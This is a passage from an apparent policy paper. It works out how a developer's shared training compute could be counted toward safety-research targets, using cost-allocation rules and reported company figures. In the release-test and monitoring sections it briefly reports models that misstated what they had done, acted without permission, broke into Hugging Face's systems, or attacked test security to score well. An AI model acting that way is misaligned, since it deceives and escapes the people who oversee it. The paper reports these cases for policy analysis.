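A charge that is subsidy-free in the basic example can exceed the ceiling if a model that takes less compute to train would serve the safety researchers equally well. The next table applies four rules to four ceilings, each set by a different substitute. All figures are in units of compute and include the 5 units used for safety experiments.

| Rule | Ceiling of 105 | Ceiling of 14 | Ceiling of 7 | Ceiling of 5 |
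|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley value or dam method | 55 | 9.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Half of the run | 55 | 55 (too high) | 55 (too high) | 55 (too high) |
| Run divided by direct compute | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 (too high) | 12.7 (too high) |
| 5.5 percent of the run | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 (too high) | 10.5 (too high) |

In the third column, an open-weight model would need 2 units of adaptation. Dividing the run in proportion to direct compute assigns safety research 12.7 units, though it could do the work alone with 7. Capability and product work gets 152.3 units, 5.7 below its floor of 158. The Shapley value falls to 6 units, the average of 7 and 5.

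The last three rules go wrong because they use only the size of the developer's own run and ignore what safety research would need elsewhere. Young and colleagues found the same problem with water supplies when they tested several rules on the six groups of Swedish municipalities. Dividing the cost by population charged the group around Malmö 34.2 million kronor, although it could have supplied itself for 20.8 million. It charged two outlying groups, which were expensive to connect, less than their incremental costs.

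The municipalities' water company nevertheless divided the cost of its actual project according to population. Young and colleagues do not find this surprising, because more sophisticated rules require information that may be unreliable or may not exist. Direct compute has a similar appeal for a developer, which can read it from a log but would find it much harder to judge whether an open-weight model is an adequate substitute.

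A developer could keep the simple measure and stay within the ceiling by first assigning each category its floor, then dividing only what is left. When the ceiling for safety research is 7, the floors are 5 for safety research and 158 for the other category, which leaves 2 of the 165 units. Dividing those 2 units in proportion to direct compute gives safety research another 0.15 units, bringing its total to about 5.2. With two categories this method always works, because safety's floor plus the entire remainder equals its ceiling.

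With more categories, a rule can keep each one within its individual limit and still overcharge several of them together. Three neighbouring groups in the Swedish study could have supplied themselves together for 27.3 million kronor, but the dam method charged them 29.8 million and the Shapley value charged them 27.7 million. The dam method does not use the cost of serving a pair or a trio. The Shapley value does, but because it takes an average, it can still charge a combination of groups more than its stand-alone cost.

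By Shapley's 1971 theorem, the Shapley value is always subsidy-free if adding a category never takes more compute as the group it joins grows. A shared run or toolkit meets this condition, so the risk of a subsidy arises mainly when no single run suits every team.

### Whether the choice rests on cost or on fairness

When safety's ceiling is 105 units, all four rules in the table give subsidy-free charges, ranging from 10.5 to 55. Critics of cost allocation can object that the choice between the rules has nothing to do with cost, because the floor and the ceiling already account for the evidence about compute. Young cites the accounting scholar A. L. Thomas for the view that cost allocation is irrational and that people should do it rarely, if at all.

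Defenders can accept most of this. Young describes cost allocation as ultimately a matter of fairness, and the preface to Young's book says there is no objective basis for attributing the costs in question to particular products. But charging 5 or 105 units is also a choice, and it needs a reason for treating two users of the same model so differently. Equal treatment is a sensible starting point when each user would need the entire run even without the other and neither makes it larger.

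Stating the principle also gives critics much more to examine than a negotiated percentage does. Anyone can check whether the rule treats similar categories differently or assigns a category compute for something it never uses, and can reject the rule if it does.

The weak point in this reply is that somebody must decide what counts as a category. If the accounts treat interpretability and auditing as separate users, the run has three users, and the Shapley value assigns a third of it to each. The two safety teams' combined charge is then 71.7 units, or 43.4 percent of the total. If the accounts instead keep safety research together and separate capability work from product work, safety's charge falls to 38.3 units, or 23.2 percent. A developer could therefore move above or below a 25 percent minimum by reorganising its teams, without changing its experiments.

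Young illustrates the same problem with a mathematician who gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago on a single trip. The travel costs could be divided among the three sponsors or among the six lectures, and Young says only that the answer depends on the context. Two categories are the natural choice for a percentage that separates safety from everything else, but a regulator would have to set them before developers calculated their shares.

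Fairness principles can also conflict with the bounds. It seems reasonable that a category's charge should never fall when the cost of serving a group that includes it rises. Young proves that, with five or more categories, no rule can guarantee this and also choose a subsidy-free division whenever one exists. In the Swedish study, under the dam method, adding 4 million kronor to the total cost reduced one group's charge by 160,000 kronor. Young and colleagues conclude that no single method is best, and that the dam method may be one of the worst for fairness.

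The purpose of the percentage may be a better guide to dividing the run than any general principle. The Shapley value has a clear rationale as a way to divide the saving from a shared run, but it is a poor measure of how much safety research a developer does. With only 1 unit of experiments, safety research would still be charged 51 of 161 units, or 31.7 percent. Dividing the run in proportion to direct compute would give 1.6 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for the original 5 units, and neither figure would change if the developer doubled the size of its run. A regulator who set a minimum share to get more experiments would therefore have good reason to prefer direct compute, as long as the charge stayed below the ceiling.

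## Safety work that is also part of making the product

A log of direct compute is of little use for attribution unless each job belongs to one category. The arguments for attributing none, all or part of the run's compute to safety research rely on safety research and product work being separate outputs, so that either could stop while the other continued unchanged. Some safety work is not separate from product work. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous behaviour before selling it, or may filter the training data that every user of the model depends on.

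The lower bound on compute attributable to safety research depends on how much compute the developer would need without that research. This amount is ambiguous when the product relies on some of the research.

### Tests that decide whether a model is released

Suppose 3 of safety's 5 units go to tests that the model must pass before the developer can sell it. A company that did no safety research would still need those tests to serve the same customers. It would use 100 units for the run, 60 for capability and product work, and 3 for the tests, or 163 in total. The developer uses 165, so safety's floor falls from 5 units to 2, or 1.2 percent of the total.

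The effect on the other bounds depends on whether the tests have any use apart from release. If safety researchers would want the results even without a product to sell, the 3 units are a shared cost, like the run. The ceiling for safety then stays at 105, and the ceiling for capability and product work rises from 160 to 163. If the tests matter only for release, the 3 units are direct product compute. The ceiling for safety then falls to 102, and the floor for capability and product work rises from 60 to 63.

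In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of its alignment results.

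Safety tests can also delay work inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that existing tests did not cover. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Capability researchers who want to work with a new model therefore depend on these tests as much as the sales team does.

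These cases are good evidence that safety test results can determine whether OpenAI releases a model. They do not show how much compute the tests used, although some tests were large. One simulation for GPT-6 Astra used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It is also unclear whether the tests are a cost of the product, because OpenAI set the release standard itself.

Safety tests are easier to classify as part of making the product if the law forbids selling an untested model, because any company serving the same customers would then have to run them. When a developer sets its own rule, the classification depends on what counts as the same product. If customers are buying a model that has passed OpenAI's tests, the tests are part of supplying it. But if the product is a model that writes code and answers questions, another company could supply one without the tests, and safety's floor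 stays at 5.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. An assistant that misreports its own actions is a bad assistant, so even a company with no interest in safety research would probably test for that, though it might test less than OpenAI does. If it would spend 1 unit of compute on tests where the developer spends 3, the lower bound on safety's compute is 4 units.

Correcting a model that fails a test can take more compute than running the test. Suppose the model fails and the developer uses another 20 units to correct it, bringing the total to 185. If the model must pass before it can be sold, a company without safety research would need 183 units, and safety's floor is still 2. If the company could have sold the uncorrected model, it would need only 160 units, and the floor is 25, or 13.5 percent of the total. Even if the developer cancels the release, the failed model's original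 training does not count as safety compute, because the developer would have trained the model anyway.

### Findings that save compute elsewhere

Safety research can also reduce the compute needed to provide the product. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests because the requests resemble dangerous ones, and a customer who rephrases and tries again uses compute twice. Suppose safety researchers find a way to prevent this, and product work takes 60 units with their finding but would take 64 without it. Closing the safety programme would save the 5 units it uses but add 4 to product work, so safety's floor is 1 unit.

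If the saving is *s* units, the floor for safety research is 5 − *s* and the ceiling for capability and product work is 160 + *s*. The other two bounds do not change. With a saving of 8 units, the floor for safety research is −3, because the developer would use 168 units without the programme and uses 165 with it.

A negative floor means that the accounts could charge the safety teams nothing for the 5 units they used, or even credit them with up to 3 units, without charging capability and product work for more compute than it would need alone. But a published share of −1.8 percent would be hard to interpret, and it would not show how many experiments the teams ran.

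Treating the floor as a measure of effort therefore understates the effort behind research that helps the product. Two programmes might each use 5 units, but the one whose findings help the product would have the lower floor. The Shapley value also falls, but half as fast, from 55 units with no saving to 51 with a saving of 8. Dean and Larsen's rule of counting mixed work as capabilities work also lowers safety's share, but by the compute the work used rather than the compute it saved.

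Recent evidence of such spillovers is mostly about quality. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. It was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in simulated office work and web browsing. Customers would want these improvements even if they knew nothing about alignment research.

Another example is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly in training without doing what its trainers wanted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this as a form of misalignment, but a programming assistant that cheats is also a poor product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which models were given very hard hacking exercises and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. GPT-5.6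 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some exercises legitimately.

To find *s*, an auditor would have to estimate how much compute the product teams would have needed to reach the same quality by themselves. OpenAI gives no such estimate. The teams might have found the same improvements on their own, since they had a commercial reason to look. In that case the saving is zero and the floor stays at 5.

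Safety measures can also increase the compute a product uses. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If customers repeated interrupted tasks, using 2 more units of compute, the developer's total would rise to 167 units and the lower bound for safety to 7.

Gan gives a reason to measure spillovers despite these difficulties. In Gan's economic model, a regulator has to divide compute before knowing which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. In the ten where safety research does not advance capability, the regulator's ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. Spillovers can make that increase much larger, and in one of the main scenarios it reaches 5.90 points in the worst case. Knowing whether a spillover exists would eliminate this increase, but knowing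 whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it.

This is because a spillover lowers the cost of safety research, so a regulator who knew about it could afford more. These results come from a model with assumed risks, and Gan did not measure spillovers at any company. But the quantity that matters most to the regulator in Gan's model is closely related to the one that reduces the lower bound on compute attributable to safety research.

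An auditor also has to avoid counting a benefit twice when release tests produce useful findings. Suppose that 3 of the 5 units are required tests and that safety work saves the product teams 4 units. If the saving comes from the tests, a company without safety research would still run them and get the saving. It would need 100 + 60 + 3 = 163 units, and safety's floor would be 2. If the saving comes from the other 2 units of research, that company would need 100 + 64 + 3 = 167 units, and the floor would be −2.

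### Safety measures inside the pretraining run

A developer can remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns the text's contents. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can train the model further and undo safeguards that the developer added later. The compute used for filtering counts toward the lower bound on safety compute if the developer would otherwise have used the unfiltered text.

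*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute needed to filter text related to biological weapons out of pretraining data. A word search checked every document for terms from a list, and about 92 percent contained too few of them to need further review. Classifying the rest with a small language model took an estimated 0.83 percent of the compute used to train the main model, and the whole procedure took less than 1 percent.

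At that rate, filtering would add 0.83 units to the 100-unit run. Safety's floor would rise to 5.83 units out of 165.83, or 3.5 percent. The filtering overhead would probably be proportionally smaller for a larger model, because filtering the same text takes the same compute whatever the model's size. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For a model ten times as large, with the same text and classifier, the overhead would be about 0.08 percent. A frontier developer might filter for many more subjects or use a larger classifier, which would raise the overhead.

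A filter could indirectly add even more compute if it made the model worse at other things and the developer had to train for longer to compensate. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such damage to unrelated abilities. Their stricter filter removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Training on less text would have taken less compute, and an accountant could have mistaken the difference for a saving due to safety research. The researchers instead repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models both trained on 550 billion words and word fragments, which is the kind of comparison the floor requires.

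The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. A developer might therefore refuse to publish a model's parameters without such a filter. The 0.83 units would then count as compute for the product, and the floor for safety would return to 5.

Developers can also add text to make a model safer. OpenAI attributes some of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but it does not say how much compute was involved. If safety researchers add text that lengthens the run by 2 percent, the run takes 102 units and safety's floor rises to 7 out of 167, or 4.2 percent. If the new text replaces ordinary text instead, 2 percent of the run still processes text chosen for safety, but the run stays at 100 units and the floor at 5 because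 none of that compute is incremental. To report this kind of safety work, a developer would have to describe its training data, because the floor would not change.

The research behind a filter can take far more compute than the filter itself. To test the effects of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models from scratch that differed mainly in their data. They stopped training once the models knew enough about biology for the experiment to work, and did not try to make them competitive with others of the same size. If a developer trained such models only for safety research, all the compute used in those runs would be incremental.

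These runs can still be small by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment). A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 2,900 times as large. If the run in the example were the size of GPT-5's, ten of the small runs would together take about a third of a unit.

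A larger experiment would affect the bounds more. If the developer used 10 units to train a model only for safety research, and the researchers still needed the frontier model for their other work, safety's floor would rise to 15 and its ceiling to 115 out of a total of 175. All 10 units would be attributed to safety, so no formula would be needed to divide them. A formula would be needed if a product team started to use the model and would otherwise have had to train one like it.

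### The compute used for monitoring

OpenAI expanded its safety monitoring after models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026, it put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and added that this varied substantially between workloads. Inference means running a trained model, whether for a customer or inside the company. It is also part of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm rewards successful attempts.

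The percentage is therefore not a share of OpenAI's total compute, and it is unrelated to the company's 2023 pledge of 20 percent for alignment research. As of August, OpenAI required the monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra used tools in any other work. In September it extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it described as having a "significant compute cost". Neither announcement gives the total compute monitored, so outsiders cannot convert the 20 percent into a share of OpenAI's total compute.

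In the running example, if the monitoring covers 20 of the 60 units of capability and product work, it takes 4 units, or 2.4 percent of a new total of 169. If it covers all 60, it takes 12 units, or 6.8 percent of 177. Applying the 20 percent overhead to the original total of 165 units, instead of only to the monitored work, would wrongly give 33 units.

Either category could be said to cause the 4 units of monitoring. If the developer would run the same work unmonitored without its safety programme, closing the programme would save the 4 units, and safety's floor is 9. Stopping capability and product work would save the same 4 units, because there would be nothing to monitor, so that category's floor rises from 60 to 64. A guard at a level crossing is a similar expense, because closing either the road or the railway would make the guard unnecessary.

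This is the opposite of a shared run, which goes ahead if either category remains. The bounds still work. Safety's charge can be from 9 to 105 units, and the charge for capability and product work from 64 to 160, as long as the two add up to 169. The Shapley value splits the monitoring equally, giving 57 units to safety and 112 to capability and product work.

If, instead, capability and product work could not go ahead without monitoring, that category would need 164 units alone, and safety's floor would stay at 5. OpenAI's recent conduct supports this reading. It held back a large reinforcement learning run and says it restarted the run on 28 August only after new safety and security requirements were in place. Even a company that did no safety research would have reason to watch for models that might break into other companies' systems.

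OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and inference in which models used tools. The company could evidently do some of this work without the new system, but chose to stop doing so. It is uncertain whether a purely commercial developer would have made the same choice, but the Hugging Face incident makes that more likely.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI regards the overhead as an internal research cost and will not bill customers for it. The overhead could still be a product cost, because a company can absorb a cost that its products cause.

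Part of the monitoring overhead may be attributable to safety research under any interpretation. OpenAI's requirement covers evaluations with tools, which can include safety experiments. If 2 of safety research's 5 units are inference of this kind, monitoring them takes another 0.4 units, which the developer would save by closing the safety programme.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. A pause adds nothing to compute measured in arithmetic operations, because idle chips perform none, but it adds to compute measured in chip-hours for as long as the chips are idle. If the idle time came to 2 units and the developer would not otherwise have paused, the floor on safety's compute would rise by 2 units. OpenAI does not report how much capacity sat idle and how much moved to other work.

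### What a category definition has to state

The table shows how much the floor on safety's compute depends on whether the product needs a given piece of safety work. It uses the figures above and assumes that no safety finding saves compute elsewhere.

| Safety work | Floor if the product needs it | Floor if it does not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release tests (3 of the original 5 units) | 2 | 5 |
| Data filter (0.83 units added) | 5 | 5.83 |
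| Monitoring (4 units added) | 5 | 9 |
| All of these together | 2 | 9.83 |

The developer uses 169.83 units of compute in total, including all of this work. The lower bound on safety's share of that total is 1.2 percent under one definition of the product and 5.8 percent under the other, even though the computation is the same in both cases.

Before anyone can compute either bound, the definition of the categories therefore has to state:

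- what product the developer must be able to supply without a safety programme, including the tests it has passed and the safeguards that come with it;
- whether those conditions come from law, from customers' contracts or from the developer's own policy, and on what date;
- whether safety research includes watching over capability and product work, or only experiments that could continue without it;
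- what the product teams would have discovered for themselves if the safety teams had not told them;
- whether the unit is arithmetic operations, chip-hours or dollars.

If a developer's own policy counts as part of the product, making a safety test compulsory under that policy lowers safety's floor. A legal minimum based on the floor would then discourage developers from adopting such policies. A regulator could avoid this by counting only legal requirements as part of the product. But if a new law made the 3 units of release tests compulsory, the floor for every developer like the one in the example would fall from 3.0 to 1.2 percent with no change in its research.

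Publishing the direct compute of such work on its own line would reduce the problem. If the accounts list 3 units for release tests and 2 for other safety research, a reader can calculate the lower bound whether or not release tests count as safety research.

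## What the bounds give on published compute figures

Developers and researchers usually publish compute figures as percentages, and two percentages are enough to calculate both bounds. Let *s* be the share of total compute that safety research uses directly, and *p* the share that goes to the shared pretraining run. Capability and product work uses the remaining 1 − *s* − *p* directly.

Without safety research, the developer would still need the run and the direct compute of capability and product work, which together make up 1 − *s* of the total. An institute that did only the safety research would need its experiments and the run. If no cheaper model would do, the bounds are therefore:

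- Floor: *s*
- Ceiling: *s* + *p*

In the running example, *s* is 3.0 percent and *p* is 60.6 percent, so the ceiling, *s* + *p*, is 63.6 percent. If a substitute for the run would take a smaller share, *a*, the ceiling falls to *s* + *a*.

The same two shares show how much of the run a developer would have to count as safety compute to reach a target *t*. Counting a fraction *f* of the run gives a reported share of *s* + *fp*, so the required fraction is

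f = (t − s) / p.

If *f* is greater than 1, the developer cannot reach the target even by counting the whole run.

These formulas work only if every share uses the same total, period and unit. The published figures come from different companies and years, so the results below are rough.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. The company published the estimate on 17 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it excluded work that improved both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs safety classifiers.

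A pretraining run makes a model more capable, so the first exclusion would almost certainly keep the run out of safety's share. If so, the 6 percent is close to safety's direct compute and a reasonable estimate of *s*. This is an inference, since neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports how Anthropic treated the run.

It is also unclear whether the total includes pretraining. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, a caution that would make most sense if it does. If Anthropic left out the pretraining run, and that run would have made up 9.6 percent of a complete total, safety's share of the complete total would be 5.4 percent.

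Excluding mixed work could make the floor too low. Suppose the safety teams also did mixed work that took 3 percent of research and development compute. The floor rises from 6 to 9 percent if that work would stop along with the safety programme, but stays at 6 percent if the capability teams would do it anyway. The floor could also be too high if the 6 percent includes release tests, because the product might need them even without a safety programme.

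Classifiers are harder to include, because those that check customers' requests do not belong in a total that covers only research and development. Their compute could still be large. Adding it would double the safety compute in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure.

News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same announcement, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research and development, whereas EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven work's share of all research and development compute. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven work could use at most half of all research and development compute, because otherwise its safety component alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. Neither reading changes the floor, but mistaking 12 percent for safety's overall share would double it.

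### How large the shared run is

The reports of Anthropic's announcement give no value for *p*, so it has to come from other companies. The best available figures are Denain and Wu's estimates of final training runs as a share of spending on research and development compute. Their figure for OpenAI is for 2024 and is now out of date.

The table combines Anthropic's 6 percent with each of the three estimates. The last column also counts half of all other research and development compute as compute used to make the shared model. All figures are percentages of research and development compute.

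| Source of *p* | *p* | Floor | Ceiling with the final run alone | Ceiling with half of the other work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6 | 6 | 15.6 | 57.8 |
| Z.ai | 12.3 | 6 | 18.3 | 59.2 |
| MiniMax | 22.6 | 6 | 28.6 | 64.3 |

The proportion for OpenAI is probably the best guide to Anthropic, since both are large companies that develop their own methods. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller and may rely more on others' published methods, in which case they would need fewer experiments for each final run. Using OpenAI's proportion, safety's share of Anthropic's research and development compute would lie between 6 and about 16 percent if only the final run counts as shared.

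The half in the last column is arbitrary. The right fraction depends on what the imaginary safety institute would know at the start. With the developer's complete training recipe, it could do only the final run, but if it had only published research, it would have to repeat many of the developer's experiments, including some that failed. The definition of stand-alone cost requires doing the work with the least compute but doesn't specify what the institute already knows, so an auditor has to state an assumption about that.

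If all research and development outside the safety programme counted as preparation for the shared model, *p* would be 94 percent and the ceiling 100 percent, which would exclude nothing. This extreme is implausible, because some experiments serve only later models, but it shows that the ceiling depends far more on how experiments are treated than on which of the three companies' figures is used. Moving from OpenAI's proportion to MiniMax's raises the ceiling by 13 percentage points, while including half of the other work raises it by 36 to 42.

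### Anthropic's filing and the company-wide total

A target might instead refer to all of a company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's first public sale of shares, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a passage that Gan quotes. The company divides this pool between its customers, its own staff, research and building models. It also reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, and that it buys most of its compute under commitments lasting several years.

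The floor holds despite these facts, because incremental cost is calculated with all other work held fixed. If Anthropic closed its safety programme, it would probably give the chips to customers the same day, and its total compute would not fall. The freed chips still count as the saving, whether the company turns them off or finds another use for them.

The compute in the pool may also be less interchangeable than the phrase implies. Anthropic warns in the same filing that it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that does not suit its needs. Gan gives the example of compute that was built for training and is left over when the training ends. An hour on such a chip might be worth much less to customers than an hour on a chip designed to serve them, so adding up chip-hours would give a misleading total.

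Gan concludes from the accounts that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. However, in a list of the model's main numbers, Gan puts paying customers at no more than 27 to 38 percent, which leaves at least 62 to 73 percent for everything else. The difference affects Gan's argument about where extra safety compute should come from. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source once its share exceeds 64 percent, even if customers could use all the compute that the research would later free. This threshold falls between the 62 and 73 percent figures.

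Compute that doesn't serve paying customers goes to safety research and internal use as well as capability research, and some of it may serve people who don't pay. The figures therefore don't establish how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, but they give a rough scale for converting the 6 percent.

If research and development took 73 percent of the company's compute, the floor for safety research would be 4.4 percent of the company's total. The ceiling would be 11.4 percent using OpenAI's proportion for the final run and 20.9 percent using MiniMax's. If research and development took 62 percent, the floor would be 3.7 percent and the ceilings would be 9.7 and 17.7 percent, respectively.

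Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the bounds of 4.4 and 11.4 percent held for all of that spending, they would differ by about $56 billion.

### One week or the life of a model

Anthropic measured a single week, and *p* can change greatly from week to week. Suppose a developer uses the same amount of research and development compute every week, and safety experiments always use 6 percent of it. A pretraining run uses 10 percent of the year's total, all within ten weeks. During those weeks the run uses 52 percent of the compute, so safety's ceiling is 58 percent. In the other 42 weeks, without a run, the ceiling equals the floor of 6 percent. For the whole year, the ceiling is 16 percent.

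A week's accounts can also include the wrong training run. The safety researchers in July were probably studying models that Anthropic had trained earlier. If a run was under way that week, they could study only partly trained versions of its model. The value of *p* for that week would therefore measure the cost of a model that most of the week's experiments did not use.

An accountant could avoid this by spreading each run over the period the model is in use, as companies spread the cost of a machine over its working life. If a run took 100 units and the model was in use for 50 weeks, each week would include 2 units. The accountant would have to adjust the total to match, leaving out runs whose models are not yet in use and adding part of the earlier ones. The floor would change slightly, because the same experiments would be a share of a different total.

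A longer period creates its own problem when compute is growing fast. Gan reports that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Suppose research and development compute grows at that rate, and a run takes half of it for the first three months of the period. The run's share of compute is then 50 percent over those three months, 6.9 percent over a year and 3.0 percent over eighteen months. With safety's share fixed at 6 percent, the ceiling falls from 56 percent to 12.9 and then to 9.0 percent, even though the run is the same.

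That calculation counts only one run. If the developer trained new models throughout the eighteen months and the safety teams studied them all, *p* would stay near its original level. The developer therefore has to specify whether its accounts cover one model's life or all its work in a given period. A year that includes at least one complete run is probably the better basis for a company-wide percentage, because choosing convenient dates can't change the result much.

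Anthropic has not presented the week its figures cover as typical. It expects the figures to change if developers agree to coordinate on slowing frontier AI development, and it hopes to keep publishing such data.

### What interpretability projects use

The compute that individual projects need gives a rough check on whether 6 percent is a plausible size for a safety programme. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or word fragment, while running the finished model takes about two because its parameters no longer have to be adjusted. If interpretability researchers recorded activations on one hundredth as much text as the model was trained on, this would take 0.33 percent of the pretraining compute.

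If the smaller network that splits the activations into features has a tenth as many parameters as the model and trains on the same hundredth of the text, training it takes another 0.1 percent of the run's compute. But researchers may want a separate network for each layer of the model, in several sizes, and training a hundred of them would take 10 percent.

Google DeepMind carried out a project on this scale in 2024, producing Gemma Scope, a public collection of several hundred such networks for the Gemma 2 family of open-weight models. The company reported that the project used about 15 percent of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The percentage would be lower if measured against the training compute of all the models covered, because the collection also includes networks for other models in the family.

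A project of the same relative size on a developer's frontier model would take 1.4 percent of research and development compute if the final run used the same share of that compute as at OpenAI, and 3.4 percent if it used the same share as at MiniMax. A safety share of 6 percent would cover four such projects in the first case but fewer than two in the second. Anthropic's figure is therefore consistent with a programme that does substantial work on large models, although it does not prove that Anthropic has one.

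The same project on a small model would add little to a developer's total compute. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. Fifteen percent of that is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5. If a developer's pretraining run takes 100 units of compute, a project like Gemma Scope would take 15 units on the resulting model and 0.1 on the small one. A low floor may therefore reflect the size of the models that safety teams study more than the number of projects they complete.

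### Which targets a developer could meet by counting the run

OpenAI's pledge, the call for a third of research budgets and the proposals for 25 percent all set much higher levels than 6 percent, but they are shares of different totals. The simplest approach is to apply each percentage to research and development compute first, with safety's direct share at 6 percent. The table shows how much of the final run a developer would have to count as safety compute to reach each level without doing any new safety work.

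| Target | *p* as at OpenAI in 2024 | *p* as at Z.ai | *p* as at MiniMax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 percent | Impossible | Impossible | 62% of the run |
| 25 percent | Impossible | Impossible | 84% of the run |
| One third | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Counting the final run alone would let a developer meet the two lower targets only if the run were as large a part of its work as at MiniMax. Even then, dividing the run equally would not be enough, because safety research's share would be 17.3 percent.

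Including half of the other research and development compute would let a developer reach 20 percent by counting about a quarter of the shared cost as safety compute, 25 percent by counting about a third to two fifths, and one third by counting about half. All these charges are subsidy-free, so they pass both tests, and a rule meant to exclude them would have to do so explicitly.

If the developer could count only direct compute and its total compute stayed the same, safety research would have to grow to 3.3 times its present size to reach 20 percent of the total, 4.2 times to reach 25 percent, and 5.6 times to reach one third.

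OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, over four years. The pledge was therefore a share of a fixed amount. If a company's compute doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 8 in the fourth, its four-year total is 15 units. Setting aside 0.2 units each year takes 5.3 percent of that total and 2.5 percent of the last year's compute. If the pledge meant 0.2 units spread over all four years, it takes 1.3 percent of the total.

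OpenAI did not state how much compute it had secured, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it pledged. Because the pledge is a fixed total, it is also easier to satisfy by counting a later training run toward it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs in 2024 cost $500 million, which is 20 percent of $2.5 billion. If OpenAI's 2023 stock of compute was worth $2.5 billion or less, counting those runs would have met the whole pledge on paper.

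OpenAI does not appear to have used this argument. It dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Those requests were for compute for the team's own experiments, the quantity *s* measures, so counting a pretraining run would not have met them.

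Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets cover salaries as well as chips, so a developer whose safety research needs many people but little compute could come much closer to devoting a third of its budget to safety than a third of its compute. "Ethical use" could also cover projects outside safety research as defined here. The one-third row in the table therefore tests a similar rule for compute, not the proposal itself.

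ptd would apply the 25 percent requirement once models reach 205 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and would raise it as models became more capable. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd assumes that every 5 points doubles the danger, but admits that this is heavily simplified. On that assumption, the requirement would begin with models almost 150 times as dangerous as Astra. ptd considers 25 percent insufficient, but defends it as a demand that companies might accept and that could lead to stricter ones.

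The result of a 25 percent rule depends heavily on whether it covers research and development compute or all of the company's compute. With research and development at 73 percent of the total, even MiniMax's proportion gives a ceiling of 20.9 percent of all compute. The developer could then meet a research and development rule by counting most of the run as safety research, but could not meet a company-wide rule.

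Dean and Larsen also give a hypothetical compute allocation for a company that has slowed its capability research. Research and development with minimal capability benefits rises to 11 percent of all compute, while capabilities research and development falls to 19 percent. If the first category is all safety research, it makes up 37 percent of research and development compute. The company would then run enough real experiments to meet a 25 percent rule based on research and development compute, but not one based on all compute.

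A limit on capability research also narrows the bounds, because the pretraining run falls under the limit. In Dean and Larsen's original example, *p* could be up to 64 percent of the company's compute, so safety's ceiling could be as high as 68 percent. After the slowdown, *p* can be at most 19 percent and the ceiling at most 30 percent. A company would have less room to meet a safety minimum by reclassifying its training if its capability compute were also capped.

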